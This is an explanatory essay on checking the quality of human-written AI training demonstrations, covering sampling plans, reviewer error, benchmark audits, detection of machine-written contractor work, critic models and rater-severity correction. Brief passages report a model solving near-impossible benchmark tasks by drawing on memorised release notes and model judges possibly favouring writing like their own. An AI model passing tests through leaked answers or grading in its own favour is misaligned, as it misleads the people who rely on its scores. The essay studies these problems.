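The two sides have to agree on what counts as good and bad. *All statistics and graphs for Attributes Acceptance Sampling*, part of the documentation for the statistics program Minitab, gives an example in which a batch with 1.5% defects should pass 95% of the time and one with 10% defects should pass 10% of the time. A plan that checks 52 items and allows two defects meets both targets. A table in the documentation compares this plan with two others that limit the customer's risk of accepting a batch with 5% defects to 5%.

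| True defect rate | 59 checks, no defects allowed | 52 checks, two allowed | 153 checks, three allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 55% pass | 98% pass | 93% pass |
| 2% | 30% pass | 91% pass | 63% pass |
| 5% | 5% pass | 51% pass | 5% pass |
| 10% | Under 1% pass | 10% pass | Under 1% pass |

The middle plan needs relatively few checks and rarely rejects a good batch, but it accepts half of all batches with 5% defects. The last plan, like the first, accepts only 5% of such batches, and it is much less likely than the first to reject a good one. But it rejects good batches more often than the middle plan does and needs nearly three times as many checks. At 15 minutes a letter, its 153 checks take an expert about 38 hours.

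A vendor that finds one defect in 59 checks may want to check another 59 demonstrations. This is reasonable if the plan accounted for it. If the vendor gives every failed batch a second chance under the same rule, a batch with 5% defects passes almost 10% of the time instead of 5%. Two-stage plans avoid this by setting separate limits for the first sample and for the two samples combined.

Past results can also change how much a vendor checks. SQC Online describes an industrial standard that requires larger samples after a run of poor batches and makes acceptance easier after a run of good ones. A vendor's staff can change more between deliveries than a factory's machines do, so good past results should count for less if the vendor has since hired, for example, thirty new writers.

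### When the expert is wrong

All these figures hold only if the expert catches every defect and never rejects a good letter. Suppose she catches only 70% of defects. Each check of a batch with 5% defects then has a 3.5% chance of exposing one, so the vendor needs 85 clean checks instead of 59 to bring the batch's chance of passing, 0.965ⁿ after n checks, down to 5% or less. If the vendor stops at 59, the batch has a 12% chance of passing.

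False alarms cause a different problem. Let s be the share of defective responses that the expert flags, and f the share of sound ones. The overall share that she flags is:

q = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose s is 70% and f is 4%. In 1,000 letters with 50 defects, she flags 35 of the defective letters and 38 of the 950 sound ones. The apparent defect rate is 7.3%, and more than half of the flags are wrong. Rearranging the formula recovers the true rate:

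p = (q − f) / (s − f)

In this example, the corrected estimate is (0.073 − 0.04) / 0.66, or 5%. The vendor has to estimate s and f by having the expert review responses of known quality, and errors in those estimates carry over to the result. Dividing by 0.66 also makes the sampling error about one and a half times as large as it was in q. In a small sample, the corrected estimate may be negative, which could mean that the batch is clean, that f is too high or that the sample was unusual.

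A rule that allows no defects doesn't work with an expert like this. Even a perfect batch would pass all 59 checks only 9% of the time. The usual remedy is to have somebody else examine each flag before it counts. This can remove most false alarms, but it can't catch defects the first expert missed, because nobody rereads the letters she passed.

METR's maintainers provide a real example of false alarms. Along with the AI changes, they reviewed 47 changes that people had written and the projects had merged years before. They didn't know which were which, and they accepted only 68% of the human ones. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

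This is the same correction with f at 32% and s at 100%, so it assumes that the maintainers never accepted a bad change. If they caught only 90% of bad changes, the adjusted score would be about 41%. The 68% comes from only 47 changes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 55% to 80%, which would put the adjusted score anywhere from about 43% to 62%. METR did not include this uncertainty in its error bars.

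### Random samples and suspicious ones

To spend less of an expert's time on letters that are probably fine, a vendor could send her those most likely to have faults, such as letters by new writers, letters that cite the law, or letters on which two graders disagreed. She will find more defects per hour, but the share of those letters with defects can't be used to estimate the defect rate of the whole batch.

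A February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified shows the difference, although it examined test items, not demonstrations. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 coding problems that developers use to test AI models. In each problem, a model must fix a fault in a real program, and automated tests check whether the fix works. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented the set as human-validated. Three experts had independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems for vague descriptions and unfair tests.

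OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports the later audit. OpenAI selected the 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any they flagged. The reviewers found material flaws in at least 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In one, the tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used a different name would fail.

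If the engineers were right about the 82, at least 82 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified are flawed, or about 16%. The 59% rate applies only to the audited problems, which OpenAI chose because a model often failed them, making impossible problems more likely to be included. The audit provides no estimate for the other 362.

The 362 problems outside the audit may have tests that are too lenient. Problems entered the audit because models failed them, so it would include those with overly strict tests but miss those whose tests let wrong solutions pass. A model may also solve an unfair problem because it saw the answer during training. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible, and in one of them the model's reasoning drew on knowledge of the project's release notes.

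Brand and Denain (2025) had earlier estimated an error rate between 5% and 10%, below the minimum from OpenAI's audit, in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI. They identified 85 problems that none of five leading systems had solved, inspected 40 of them and judged 14 invalid. Applying that rate to all the unsolved problems gave an error rate of about 6% for the whole set, and extending it to problems that only one or two systems had solved gave 10%.

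Brand and Denain deliberately judged the problems strictly to find an upper bound, so a lenient definition of a flaw doesn't easily explain the gap. The two audits covered different problems, and their reviewers may still have applied different standards. But Brand and Denain also assumed that problems most systems could solve had no flaws, and they had no random sample to test this. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed", though it still gives the estimate of 5% to 10%.

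A project can use both targeted and random samples if it keeps them separate. Suppose OpenAI also drew 60 problems at random from the other 362 and found three flawed. At that 5% rate, about 18 of the 362 would be flawed. Adding the 82 already found gives a total of about 100, or 20% of the set. A vendor could do the same by having an expert read every letter that cites the law and a random sample of the rest.

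### Two audits from 2026

*QUEST* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the more detailed recent audits of fine-tuning data. QUEST is a family of models that research questions on the web. Their training demonstrations are records of another model's searches and final answers, so the audit shows how people checked training data but not how good human writers are. The researchers sampled 100 objective tasks, whose answers can be verified, and 100 open-ended tasks, which call for a report. Annotators first reviewed shared examples until they applied similar criteria. Some of the objective tasks took more than an hour to inspect.

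The final answer was correct in all 100 objective tasks, and 98 of the 100 reports from open-ended tasks passed. Of the two that failed, one left out key points and the other repeated paragraphs. With samples of this size, the error rate on objective tasks is below 3% at 95% confidence, and the failure rate on open-ended tasks could be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%.

The audit also covered the tasks and their rubrics, and pass rates for each part ranged from 96% to 100%. A customer would also want to know how many tasks had no fault in any part. In the open-ended sample, two tasks, four rubrics and two reports failed. If each fault was in a different task, 8% of that sample had a fault, although no single part failed more than 4% of the time.

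Xie and colleagues report more than 95% agreement between annotators, but chance alone would produce about that much if the shared examples passed about as often as the audited ones. The researchers also treated each task's rubric as the definition of what the task was meant to ask, so they counted any mismatch as a fault in the question. The dataset already excluded any objective demonstration that had not earned full marks from an automated evaluator. Before that filter was applied, a check of 50 evaluation scripts had found rubric errors in six.

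For GAMUT, Chen and colleagues audited 10% of completed jobs for both the questions and the rubrics. The auditors returned rubric jobs with comments on difficult cases, which probably helped the annotators improve. The paper doesn't report how many jobs failed the audit. Rubrics had to be supported by web pages, so annotators opened each cited page and dropped any that didn't support the rubric, but a rubric could still repeat a page's mistake.

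Checking 10% of a batch establishes more when the batch is large. In a batch of 200, 10% is 20 checks, and if all 20 are clean, they rule out only a defect rate of 14% or more. In a batch of 2,000, 200 clean checks rule out a rate of 1.5% or more. A customer should therefore ask how many demonstrations were checked and how many defects were found, not what percentage was checked.

### Disagreement and mediocre work

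METR's maintainers rejected a third of the human-written changes, disagreeing with the experts who had merged them. The disagreement was only partly about quality. On average, the maintainers rated the human changes 90% of the way to being acceptable, and they rated about 85% of them at least 80% of the way there. The two groups often seem to have agreed that a change was nearly good enough but differed over whether it was ready to merge. We can't tell from the study how closely the four maintainers would have agreed with one another, because METR never had two of them review the same change. The maintainers also worked without the automated checks that would normally accompany a change.

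Huang and colleagues don't report agreement between their auditors either, explaining that much of the feedback came from joint discussions and that a senior auditor reviewed all the final work. Discussion can produce better answers than separate votes, but outsiders can't tell whether another senior auditor would have approved the same answers. A vendor can check by having a second expert review part of the sample independently. If one adviser calls the missing deposit scheme a defect and another doesn't, the customer should decide and add the decision to the definition of a defect.

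Counting defects works poorly when nothing is badly wrong. METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier study of 18 software tasks, found that AI systems often wrote code that worked but was hard to use as it stood, because of poor tests, formatting or general quality. Response A is the equivalent among letters. It contains no false statement, breaks no instruction and offends nobody. If only faults like those count as defects, an expert could read 59 letters like Response A and report a perfect batch. A broader definition, such as "a letter I wouldn't want a model to imitate", would catch them, but experts would disagree about where to draw the line, as the maintainers did.

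It is better to have the expert record defects and also grade every letter in the sample from 1 to 5. The customer can then distinguish a batch with 1% defects and an average grade of 3.1 from one with 3% defects and an average of 4.3. The customer might well prefer the second, particularly if a fact check can remove most of the defects.

A small sample of grades is also enough for a useful average. With the illustrative variances used earlier for holistic grading (1.0 between responses, 0.3 for severity and 0.7 for everything else), 59 grades give the batch's average with a typical error of 0.17 points, before counting severity. If one expert grades all 59 letters, her severity affects every grade and adds a typical error of 0.55 points, which grading more letters would not reduce. Dividing the same letters equally among four experts would halve the error from severity.

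## Machine-written submissions and machine help for reviewers

A housing adviser who can judge whether a letter would help the tenant may still be unable to tell whether a person wrote it. The tenant could send Response B even if a chatbot had written it, but the customer still has reasons to care, most of which can't be seen in a single letter.

### Why authorship matters when the letter is good

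One reason is that anyone who wants a model's text can prompt the model directly, probably for less than it costs to pay a worker who secretly does the same, as Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) point out in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*.

A second reason is that machine-written responses tend to resemble one another. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), workers summarised medical abstracts, and software classified each summary as human or machine-written. The machine-written summaries kept more of the essential keywords (40% against 31%) but scored higher on a measure of sameness (46% against 27%). A reviewer who graded them one at a time might well prefer the machine-written ones, and would notice the sameness only after reading many of them. A batch of near-identical responses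 gives the model little of the variety that judgment-based guidance is meant to allow.

Machine-written demonstrations can also pass on a model's mistakes. Ye and colleagues trained large models on demonstrations from a smaller, error-prone model. The large models did better than the small one, but worse than when trained on correct demonstrations. A writer today would probably use a much stronger model, which should make fewer mistakes, but the customer wouldn't know which model it was or which mistakes to check for.

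The customer has to say which kinds of help it forbids, because otherwise two reviewers can agree about what a writer did and still disagree about whether she broke a rule. Few people would object to a spellchecker, and most would object if a writer pasted in a whole machine-written letter, but asking a chatbot for an outline or smoother grammar falls in between. Researchers who commission writing online disagree about where to draw the line. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, asked them when workers may use AI. Of the 120 who answered, 14 said never and 61 described situations in which some help might be acceptable, most often editing or grammar.

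### Removals from OpenAI projects

*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media in September 2026, describes contractors who rate and criticise ChatGPT's responses and others who review those contractors' work. It doesn't mention written demonstrations, but reviewers of demonstrations face the same problem of contractors using AI to do their work.

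Some of the account comes from internal documents that 404 Media obtained. One says the projects can include more than ten thousand contractors. Another says reviewers should watch for AI use but must not use GPTZero or any other detection tool, because such tools are unreliable. Reviewers should "judge the overall pattern, not one clue", and should not tell the people they review why they suspect AI. Reviewers must not use AI either, even for grammar or translation.

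The claims about how often people lose their jobs come from anonymous workers, and nobody gave a count. Two of three contractors told Cox that people had been removed for using AI, and one said this happens "all the time". One admitted using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited the "authenticity" of their work.

Two of the contractors worked for the vendor Mercor. A Mercor spokesperson said that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detecting misuse, and that it immediately removes an expert from a project after confirming that they used AI for a task. The statement doesn't explain what counts as confirmation.

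A ban on AI doesn't guarantee human judgment, since work done entirely by a person can still be worse than useless. Another unnamed contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they chose between responses at random or deliberately picked the worst one.

### How often people submit machine-written work

Published estimates of AI use run from 1% to 84%, largely because researchers have measured different things on different platforms. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues gave a summarising task to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and then on Prolific, a platform for recruiting research participants. They estimated AI use with software they had trained for that purpose. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) relied on participants' own reports of AI use. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin,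 2026) used a five-minute survey about drones on both platforms to look for suspicious copying and pasting, as well as admissions of AI use.

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) had more direct evidence in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 people who used it at least weekly and matched the histories to 712,930 submissions those people had made on Prolific.

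| Source | Platform and period | Evidence | Estimated AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Mechanical Turk, June 2023 | Trained software | 33–46% of 46 summaries |
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Prolific, July 2023 | Trained software | 33–35% of 168 summaries |
| Zhang and colleagues | An online research platform, published 2025 | Participants' own reports | 34% of participants |
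| Xu and Malkin | Prolific, summer 2025 | Copying, pasting and admissions | 8% of 50 participants |
| Xu and Malkin | Mechanical Turk, summer 2025 | Copying, pasting and admissions | 84% of 49 participants |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Prolific, December 2022 to February 2026 | Donated ChatGPT histories | 1% of submissions |

Despite the 1% figure, about 68% of the 408 workers had used AI at least once. Most did so rarely, and 21 of them accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. The true rate for Prolific could be higher, because the 1% leaves out other chatbots, which most of these workers also used, or lower, because people who use ChatGPT every week probably rely on it more than the average Prolific worker.

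The source of the workers matters. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 survey responses from 12 companies, but about 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth. Prolific funded the study and built the detector, so it had an interest in the outcome. Even so, a customer that buys from several vendors should probably expect similar differences and measure each vendor separately.

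None of these figures come from people writing demonstrations. Summarising an abstract is closer to that work than answering a survey is, since a worker can hand the whole task to a chatbot. Sehgal and colleagues also found AI use more often on longer and better-paid tasks, and a demonstration is usually both. Vendors screen their writers and can dismiss them, which should lower the rate of AI use. A vendor that assumed a rate of 1% or 30% would be guessing.

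Ordinary quality review seems to catch almost no AI use. On Prolific, researchers approved 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions and 99.7% of the others. Even where the records showed that the instructions prohibited AI, researchers paid for all 60 assisted submissions that had a payment decision.

### How well readers and software can tell

In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues gave GPTZero ten summaries that ChatGPT had written, and it identified six as machine-written. Their own software classified at least 97% of test summaries correctly, but its task was narrow. The summaries covered just 16 abstracts, the machine-written ones all came from ChatGPT, and the researchers had human summaries from before ChatGPT existed. A vendor with thousands of different prompts has no comparable set of demonstrations that it knows people wrote.

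Some readers are very good at recognising machine-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, had annotators label 300 articles as human-written or machine-written. The majority vote of five people who often used language models for writing, but had no special training, was wrong about only one article and beat most of the detectors tested. Earlier studies that Xu and Malkin cite found raters little better than chance, so experience with chatbots may explain the difference.

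A reviewer with one short letter has a harder task. She has less text to judge than an article would give her, and she doesn't have four colleagues to outvote her mistakes. A person may also have written part of the letter and a model the rest, whereas Russell and colleagues asked only whether a person or a model had written each article. Models have also changed since that study.

Xu and Malkin's two raters agreed fairly well about which survey responses looked machine-written (0.72 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance). However, they did not suspect 11 participants whose copying, pasting or own admission suggested AI use, and they suspected 6 for whom there was no such evidence. The researchers had no independent record of authorship, so nobody knows whether the raters were right in those 17 cases.

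Writing that suggests AI use in a survey can be a sign of competence in a demonstration. The participants whom Xu and Malkin suspected of using AI wrote longer, more polished and more detailed answers than the rest. Most people don't polish survey answers, so polish is some evidence of AI use there. But vendors hire demonstration writers for their polish, so a reviewer who treats it as suspicious will accuse the best writers most often.

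Fast completion is also a doubtful sign of AI use. Of the 44 researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey who had seen AI use in their data, 28 had relied on unusually fast completion as a sign. But Xu and Malkin's suspected AI users took longer than the others (a median of about ten minutes versus six), though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose a vendor receives 1,000 letters, 100 of them machine-written. A reviewer who catches 80% of the machine-written letters and wrongly flags 5% of the human-written ones will flag 80 machine-written letters and 45 human-written ones, so 36% of her 125 flags will be wrong.

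That share depends heavily on how common machine-written letters are. With the same reviewer:

| Machine-written letters per 1,000 | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | About 50 | 86% |
| 100 | 80 | 45 | 36% |
| 300 | 240 | 35 | 13% |

If a vendor keeps AI use rare, most of its accusations will therefore be false, even though its reviewers are as skilled as before.

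If the vendor adds a second, equally skilled reviewer and acts only when both flag a letter, it will catch 64 of the 100 machine-written letters and wrongly flag about 2 human-written ones, provided the reviewers' errors are independent. The benefit is much smaller if both reviewers distrust the same formal style.

Evidence about a writer builds up over many letters, but so do false alarms. An honest writer who submits 20 letters has a 64% chance of at least one wrong flag, so a vendor that dismissed people after a single flag would soon lose most of its honest writers. Somebody who used a chatbot for all 20 letters would average 16 flags. If errors fell at random, a threshold of 8 flags would separate chatbot users from honest writers almost perfectly. But errors probably don't fall at random, and an honest writer whose natural style triggers a flag on 30% of letters would have about a 23%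 chance of reaching 8 flags.

The vendor can set different standards of evidence for excluding letters and for dismissing the people who submitted them. Leaving all 125 flagged letters out of the training set removes 45 good letters but reduces the machine-written share from 10% to about 2%, which may be worthwhile. Dismissal needs much better evidence. Of the 44 researchers in one survey who had seen workers use AI, 17 rejected the submissions and 17 blocked the workers. Velutharambath and colleagues, who ran the survey, question whether it is ethical to penalise workers on such unreliable signals.

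### Appeals and the writing record

The document that 404 Media obtained tells reviewers not to share their reasons for suspecting AI use, because people can hide it more easily when they know what reviewers look for. That precaution is sensible, but it makes a fair appeal difficult, since a writer can't easily answer an accusation that nobody will explain. One solution is to have someone other than the accuser hear the appeal, with access to the full evidence, and invite the writer to show how she produced the letter.

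Records of the writing process can help the reviewer. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (Asher, Gold and colleagues, 2026) examined keystroke data from 928 participants on Prolific. The researchers flagged anyone who had pasted text or typed far fewer keys than the response needed, then compared the keystrokes with the final response by hand. The manual step matters because a writer might have an innocent reason to paste, such as adding a quotation or a draft from her own word processor. In Xu and Malkin's survey, 31% of responses involved at least one copy or paste. A vendor that intends to rely on such records should tell writers in advance and ask them to draft in its editor.

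Suppose the writer of Response B appeals. Her drafts show that she first asked for the money within seven days, changed this to fourteen, and added the itemised account later. She can also explain these choices to the person hearing the appeal and, if doubts remain, write another short letter during a call. None of this proves that she wrote the letter herself, but it is far better evidence than the letter's style.

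Trying to prevent AI use can lower the quality of people's work. When Veselovsky and colleagues directly asked workers not to use language models and showed them the text as an image, estimated use fell from 28% to 16%. But among the summaries that their software classed as human, those from workers who had been asked directly kept fewer essential keywords. Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting for one group on Mechanical Turk, and 29% of that group's responses were useless, such as "yes" in answer to an open question. Better-paid writers might react differently, but a vendor should check that its precautions don't reduce quality.

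### A model as the reviewer's assistant

Human reviewers also miss faults, which is the main argument for giving them a machine assistant. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues described an early example, a critic model called CriticGPT. Ye and colleagues cite that work as finding flaws in ChatGPT training data that had been rated "flawless".

A critic model also raises false alarms, which a person has to check. Suppose 50 of 1,000 letters have defects, and a reviewer working alone finds 35. The model then checks every letter and flags 230 possible defects. Of these flags, 40 are correct, including 12 of the 15 defects she missed, and 190 are false alarms. If she spends three minutes on each flag and judges them all correctly, she finds the 12 additional defects in eleven and a half hours. A second person spending ten minutes on each letter would need 167 hours.

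The benefit depends on how she handles the other 190 complaints. If she wrongly accepts one in ten of them, she rejects 19 sound letters to remove 12 defective ones. Complaints she can check quickly, such as "this Act does not exist" or "the letter sets no deadline", are less risky than ones like "the tone could be warmer".

Velutharambath and colleagues used a language model to help analyze their own survey. Two of them read 127 written answers and compiled a list of 26 themes. Separately, they asked Qwen 3.5 to do the same. Its list was full of near-duplicates, but it included two themes the researchers had missed and decided to add. The two readers had formed their own views before they saw the model's list, so the list could add to their analysis without steering it. A third human reader might have found the same two themes, though at greater cost.

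Models can also sort more material than people could read. Sehgal and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna decide which ChatGPT exchanges had helped with a submission, then compared its decisions with human annotations for 100 submissions and found a kappa of 0.76. However, the model could see the conversations themselves, which are much stronger evidence of AI use than a finished letter.

Judging quality is harder for a model, partly because it may favour writing like its own. If a model has learned in training that a good letter ends with a friendly hope for a quick solution, it may write such endings and also reward them in the letters it reviews. It would then prefer Response A's tone and suggest softening Response B. Writers who followed its advice would start to sound like the model, and machine-written letters would pass review more easily than human ones. Such a bias might partly explain why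 the Center for AI Safety's automated judge accepted more AI work than people did, though the judge may simply have been lenient.

A vendor can test for this bias with, say, 200 pairs of letters, one human-written and one machine-written, that experts consider equally good. The model picks the better letter from each pair, without labels showing who wrote which. An unbiased model should pick the machine-written letter about 100 times. If the model picks it 130 times, chance is a very unlikely explanation, and the vendor shouldn't use that model to grade letters. It might still use the model to look for invented laws.

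### Banning AI and supplying it

The ban on reviewers using AI in the OpenAI projects has several plausible justifications. A reviewer who pastes a letter into a chatbot and copies its verdict has added nothing, and the customer can't tell which of her verdicts are her own. The contractors on one project also read real users' conversations, which can contain personal information that shouldn't go into outside software. And a reviewer who uses AI herself would have trouble justifying removing others for it.

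These objections apply mainly to reviewers who choose their own tools and don't disclose them. A project could keep the ban and give every reviewer the same critic, run on the project's own systems with every comment logged. The reviewer would grade the letter before seeing the comments, and then either keep her grade or change it and give a reason. The project would record both grades, so it could have an expert read a sample of the letters whose grades had changed and check whether the critic had made reviewers more accurate or only more likely to agree with it.

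## Checking the reviewers

A reviewer who misreads the guidance can do more damage than a writer who misreads it, because she can pass the same fault in letters from every writer she reviews. HumanSignal's *How to Review Tasks in Label Studio*, a guide to the company's annotation software, notes that in a project with only one layer of review, a reviewer's mistakes go straight into production. The software shows reviewers how many tasks they have reviewed, how long they took, and what share they accepted, fixed or rejected. These figures don't show whether the verdicts were right, since a reviewer who rejects 30% of letters may be harsh or may have weak writers.

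### Seeded items

A seeded item is a response of known quality that a project slips into a reviewer's ordinary work. Exam boards in England use them on a large scale, as Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira (2016) describe in *Marking consistency metrics*, a report for the exams regulator Ofqual. Senior examiners choose some candidates' answers and give each a "definitive" mark. Software mixes these answers into other examiners' work, typically at a rate of about 5%, and the examiners don't know which they are. If an examiner's mark is too far from the definitive one, the board may give her guidance, retrain her or stop her from marking.

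In 2015, examiners gave the definitive mark to about 95% of seeded physics answers, but most of those questions were short and fairly objective. Across subjects, exact agreement fell as questions were worth more marks. *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (2020) recommends seeded items for objective work with strictly defined answers, and warns that they take a long time to prepare. A task such as writing a letter to a landlord has no answer key, so a vendor has to create one by agreement.

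Suppose five experts separately read each letter that the vendor might use, and quote or describe any defect they find. The vendor uses the letter as a seeded defect only if at least four experts name the same fault. Letters that split the panel go to whoever maintains the guidance instead, since it would be unfair to fail a reviewer on a question the experts couldn't settle. The vendor should also keep the experts' reasons, because reviewers will want to challenge some verdicts.

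An item can be hard to get right and still have a certain answer, so requiring agreement need not favour easy items. For example, a reviewer can easily miss an invented Act of Parliament, but nobody can defend it once someone has looked it up.

Seeded items also have to look like ordinary work. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, with 90 online annotators who chose between pairs of responses. Some test questions were ordinary pairs with a clear answer, while others contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option". The ordinary-looking questions better separated accurate annotators from inaccurate ones. This is likely because people can easily spot an attention check, pass it, and still do the real task badly (*A General Model for Aggregating Annotations*, 2023).

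*Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms* (2025) shows how much recognisable test items can distort results. The researchers retested 26 workers with a suspicious record, found a systematic pattern in their answers, and advised that a file's metadata should not correspond to the expected answer. Workers who passed the old test items rated lightly compressed video at about −1.9 on average, where 0 means no visible difference from the original. With new items, the average was −0.1, close to what theory predicts. Reviewers could similarly recognise a seeded letter by an old date or a missing writer number.

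About half the seeded items should be good letters, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every defect. Some of the good letters should be unconventional. Response D, for example, is 60 words long and has no thanks or pleasantries. It says that the flat was clean, encloses the photographs and asks for £900 by a date two weeks away. The panel agrees that it would work. HumanSignal tells reviewers not to penalise a correct response for taking a different approach, but conventional letters can't show whether reviewers follow this advice. A panel of like-minded experts may never agree that letters like Response D are good, so the vendor could look for candidates among letters that divided graders and that a senior reader later passed.

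Two reviewers might score as follows on 40 seeded letters:

| | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defective letters caught | 14 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Conventional good letters rejected | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Unconventional good letters rejected | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Reviewer 1 caught 70% of the defects, with a 95% Wilson interval of roughly 48% to 85%. The Wilson method gives a slightly narrower interval than the exact method used earlier for a writer's wins. Reviewer 2's interval is 70% to 97%, so her lead on defects could easily be luck. Her treatment of unconventional letters is much harder to attribute to luck, since chance would produce such a large gap between the two reviewers less than 1% of the time. Her overall score of 29 correct verdicts out of 40 would not have shown this problem.

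At a seeding rate of 5%, a reviewer has to read 800 letters to encounter 40 seeded ones. At 40 letters a day, that takes four working weeks.

Seeded items can reveal only the faults that the panel knew about. If no housing adviser sat on it, nobody would have seeded a letter that fails to mention the deposit protection scheme. Reviewers may also remember items they have seen before, especially if they received feedback on them. Rhead and colleagues add that exam boards could make marking look better by dropping the items that many examiners fail, although those may be the most useful ones. If most examiners disagree with the definitive mark, however, that mark may be wrong, so someone should reread the item. A later Ofqual report, *Marking consistency metrics an update*, acknowledges that some answers may have more than one legitimate mark, which the system doesn't capture. A vendor could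 allow for this by recording the right grade for a letter as "4 or 5".

### Second readings and drift

A second reading of live work can find problems that nobody thought to plant as a test. Some English exam boards choose longer answers at random and have two examiners mark each one without seeing each other's marks. In one version, the second examiner is always senior, and her mark stands.

A senior reviewer can do the same with a random sample of each reviewer's letters, as long as the sample includes rejected ones. If she reads only accepted letters, she may find defects that the reviewer missed, but she will never find a good letter that the reviewer threw away. She will sometimes be wrong herself. *Marking and moderation*, a page on the British government's website, explains that exam boards normally allow small differences between a teacher's marks and a moderator's because the two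 can legitimately differ.

Reviewers' standards also drift over time. The vendor can detect this by comparing each reviewer's grades with the senior reader's each week. That comparison fails if the senior reader's standard has moved in the same direction, as it might if the whole team discusses its work every Monday. Regrading letters from six months ago would expose a shared shift, though the vendor should first check whether the guidance has changed since then.

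### Correcting for severity

When one reviewer is consistently harsher than another, the vendor can adjust their grades. The usual tool is the many-facet Rasch model, which examiners have used since the late 1980s. It relates the chance of each grade to the chance of the next one up:

log(P(next higher grade) / P(current grade)) = quality − severity − step difficulty

Each letter has its own quality value, and each reviewer has a severity value. The step difficulty is how hard it is to move up from one grade to the next. When a form has several questions, researchers usually also subtract a term for each question's difficulty, as *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) does for different aspects of a summary.

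Suppose a letter has a quality of 1.5, and the four steps from grade 1 up to grade 5 have difficulties of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The pass mark is 4, so the step from 3 to 4 matters most. For a lenient reviewer with a severity of −1, the log-odds of a 4 rather than a 3 are 1.5 + 1 − 0.5 = 2, which means odds of about 7.4 to 1. For a harsh reviewer with a severity of 1, they are 1.5 − 1 − 0.5 = 0, or even odds. Applying the formula to all four steps gives:

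| Reviewer | Severity | Chance of a 4 rather than a 3 | Chance of passing (4 or 5) | Average grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | −1 | 88% | 96% | 4.7 |
| Average | 0 | 73% | 83% | 4.2 |
| Harsh | 1 | 50% | 49% | 3.5 |

The same letter almost always passes with one reviewer and fails about half the time with the other. The model estimates the letter's quality and each reviewer's severity from many such grades. It can then calculate the expected grade from a reviewer of average severity, here 4.2. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) calculates this kind of "fair average" for learners' essays.

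The model can separate harsh reviewers from weak writers only if several reviewers grade some of the same letters. If the harsh reviewer reads only one group of writers and the lenient reviewer only another, low grades in the first group could come from harsh grading or weak writing. If both graded the same 30 letters, the difference between their average grades would give the gap in their severity to within about 0.4 grade points, assuming the residual variance of 0.7 from the earlier example.

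In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) applied the model to human ratings of news summaries. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries from 19 sources, most of them AI models, for an OpenAI study. Three raters were consistently lenient. Three others tended to be severe, and one of these also kept to the middle of the scale. T5 had the highest raw average among the AI models. After the correction, two models trained on human feedback moved ahead of both T5 and the human-written summaries.

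That change in the ranking needs confirmation. Most raters had scored all 19 summaries of each article they read, so a harsh rater should have lowered every source's average by a similar amount. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also fitted the model separately for each source, because they couldn't estimate a joint version, and the separate scales may not be comparable. They call the work a proof of concept. Their results on individual raters may be more useful in practice, since a project can retrain a rater who avoids the ends of the scale.

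The basic model assumes that each reviewer's severity is constant. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that severity may vary over a session, and that a rating may depend on the items before it. Severity may also depend on the kind of letter. If a reviewer is harsh only towards blunt letters, the correction would raise all her grades, including those for gentle letters that she already overrates. Because the model measures reviewers against one another, it can't detect a mistake that they all share.

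### Targets and their side effects

How a project pays and ranks its reviewers can undo careful checks. Most research and reporting on this covers annotators in general, so some of what follows about reviewers is inference.

The news site bianet describes a contractor it calls Victoria, who worked for an AI developer through a vendor. The developer cut the time allowed for each task, and workers weren't paid for tasks that ran over. By her account, team leads rarely answered requests for clarification, and colleagues worried openly that one badly rated task could end their contracts. Her account doesn't cover how reviewers are paid, but similar pressure would probably encourage them to skim.

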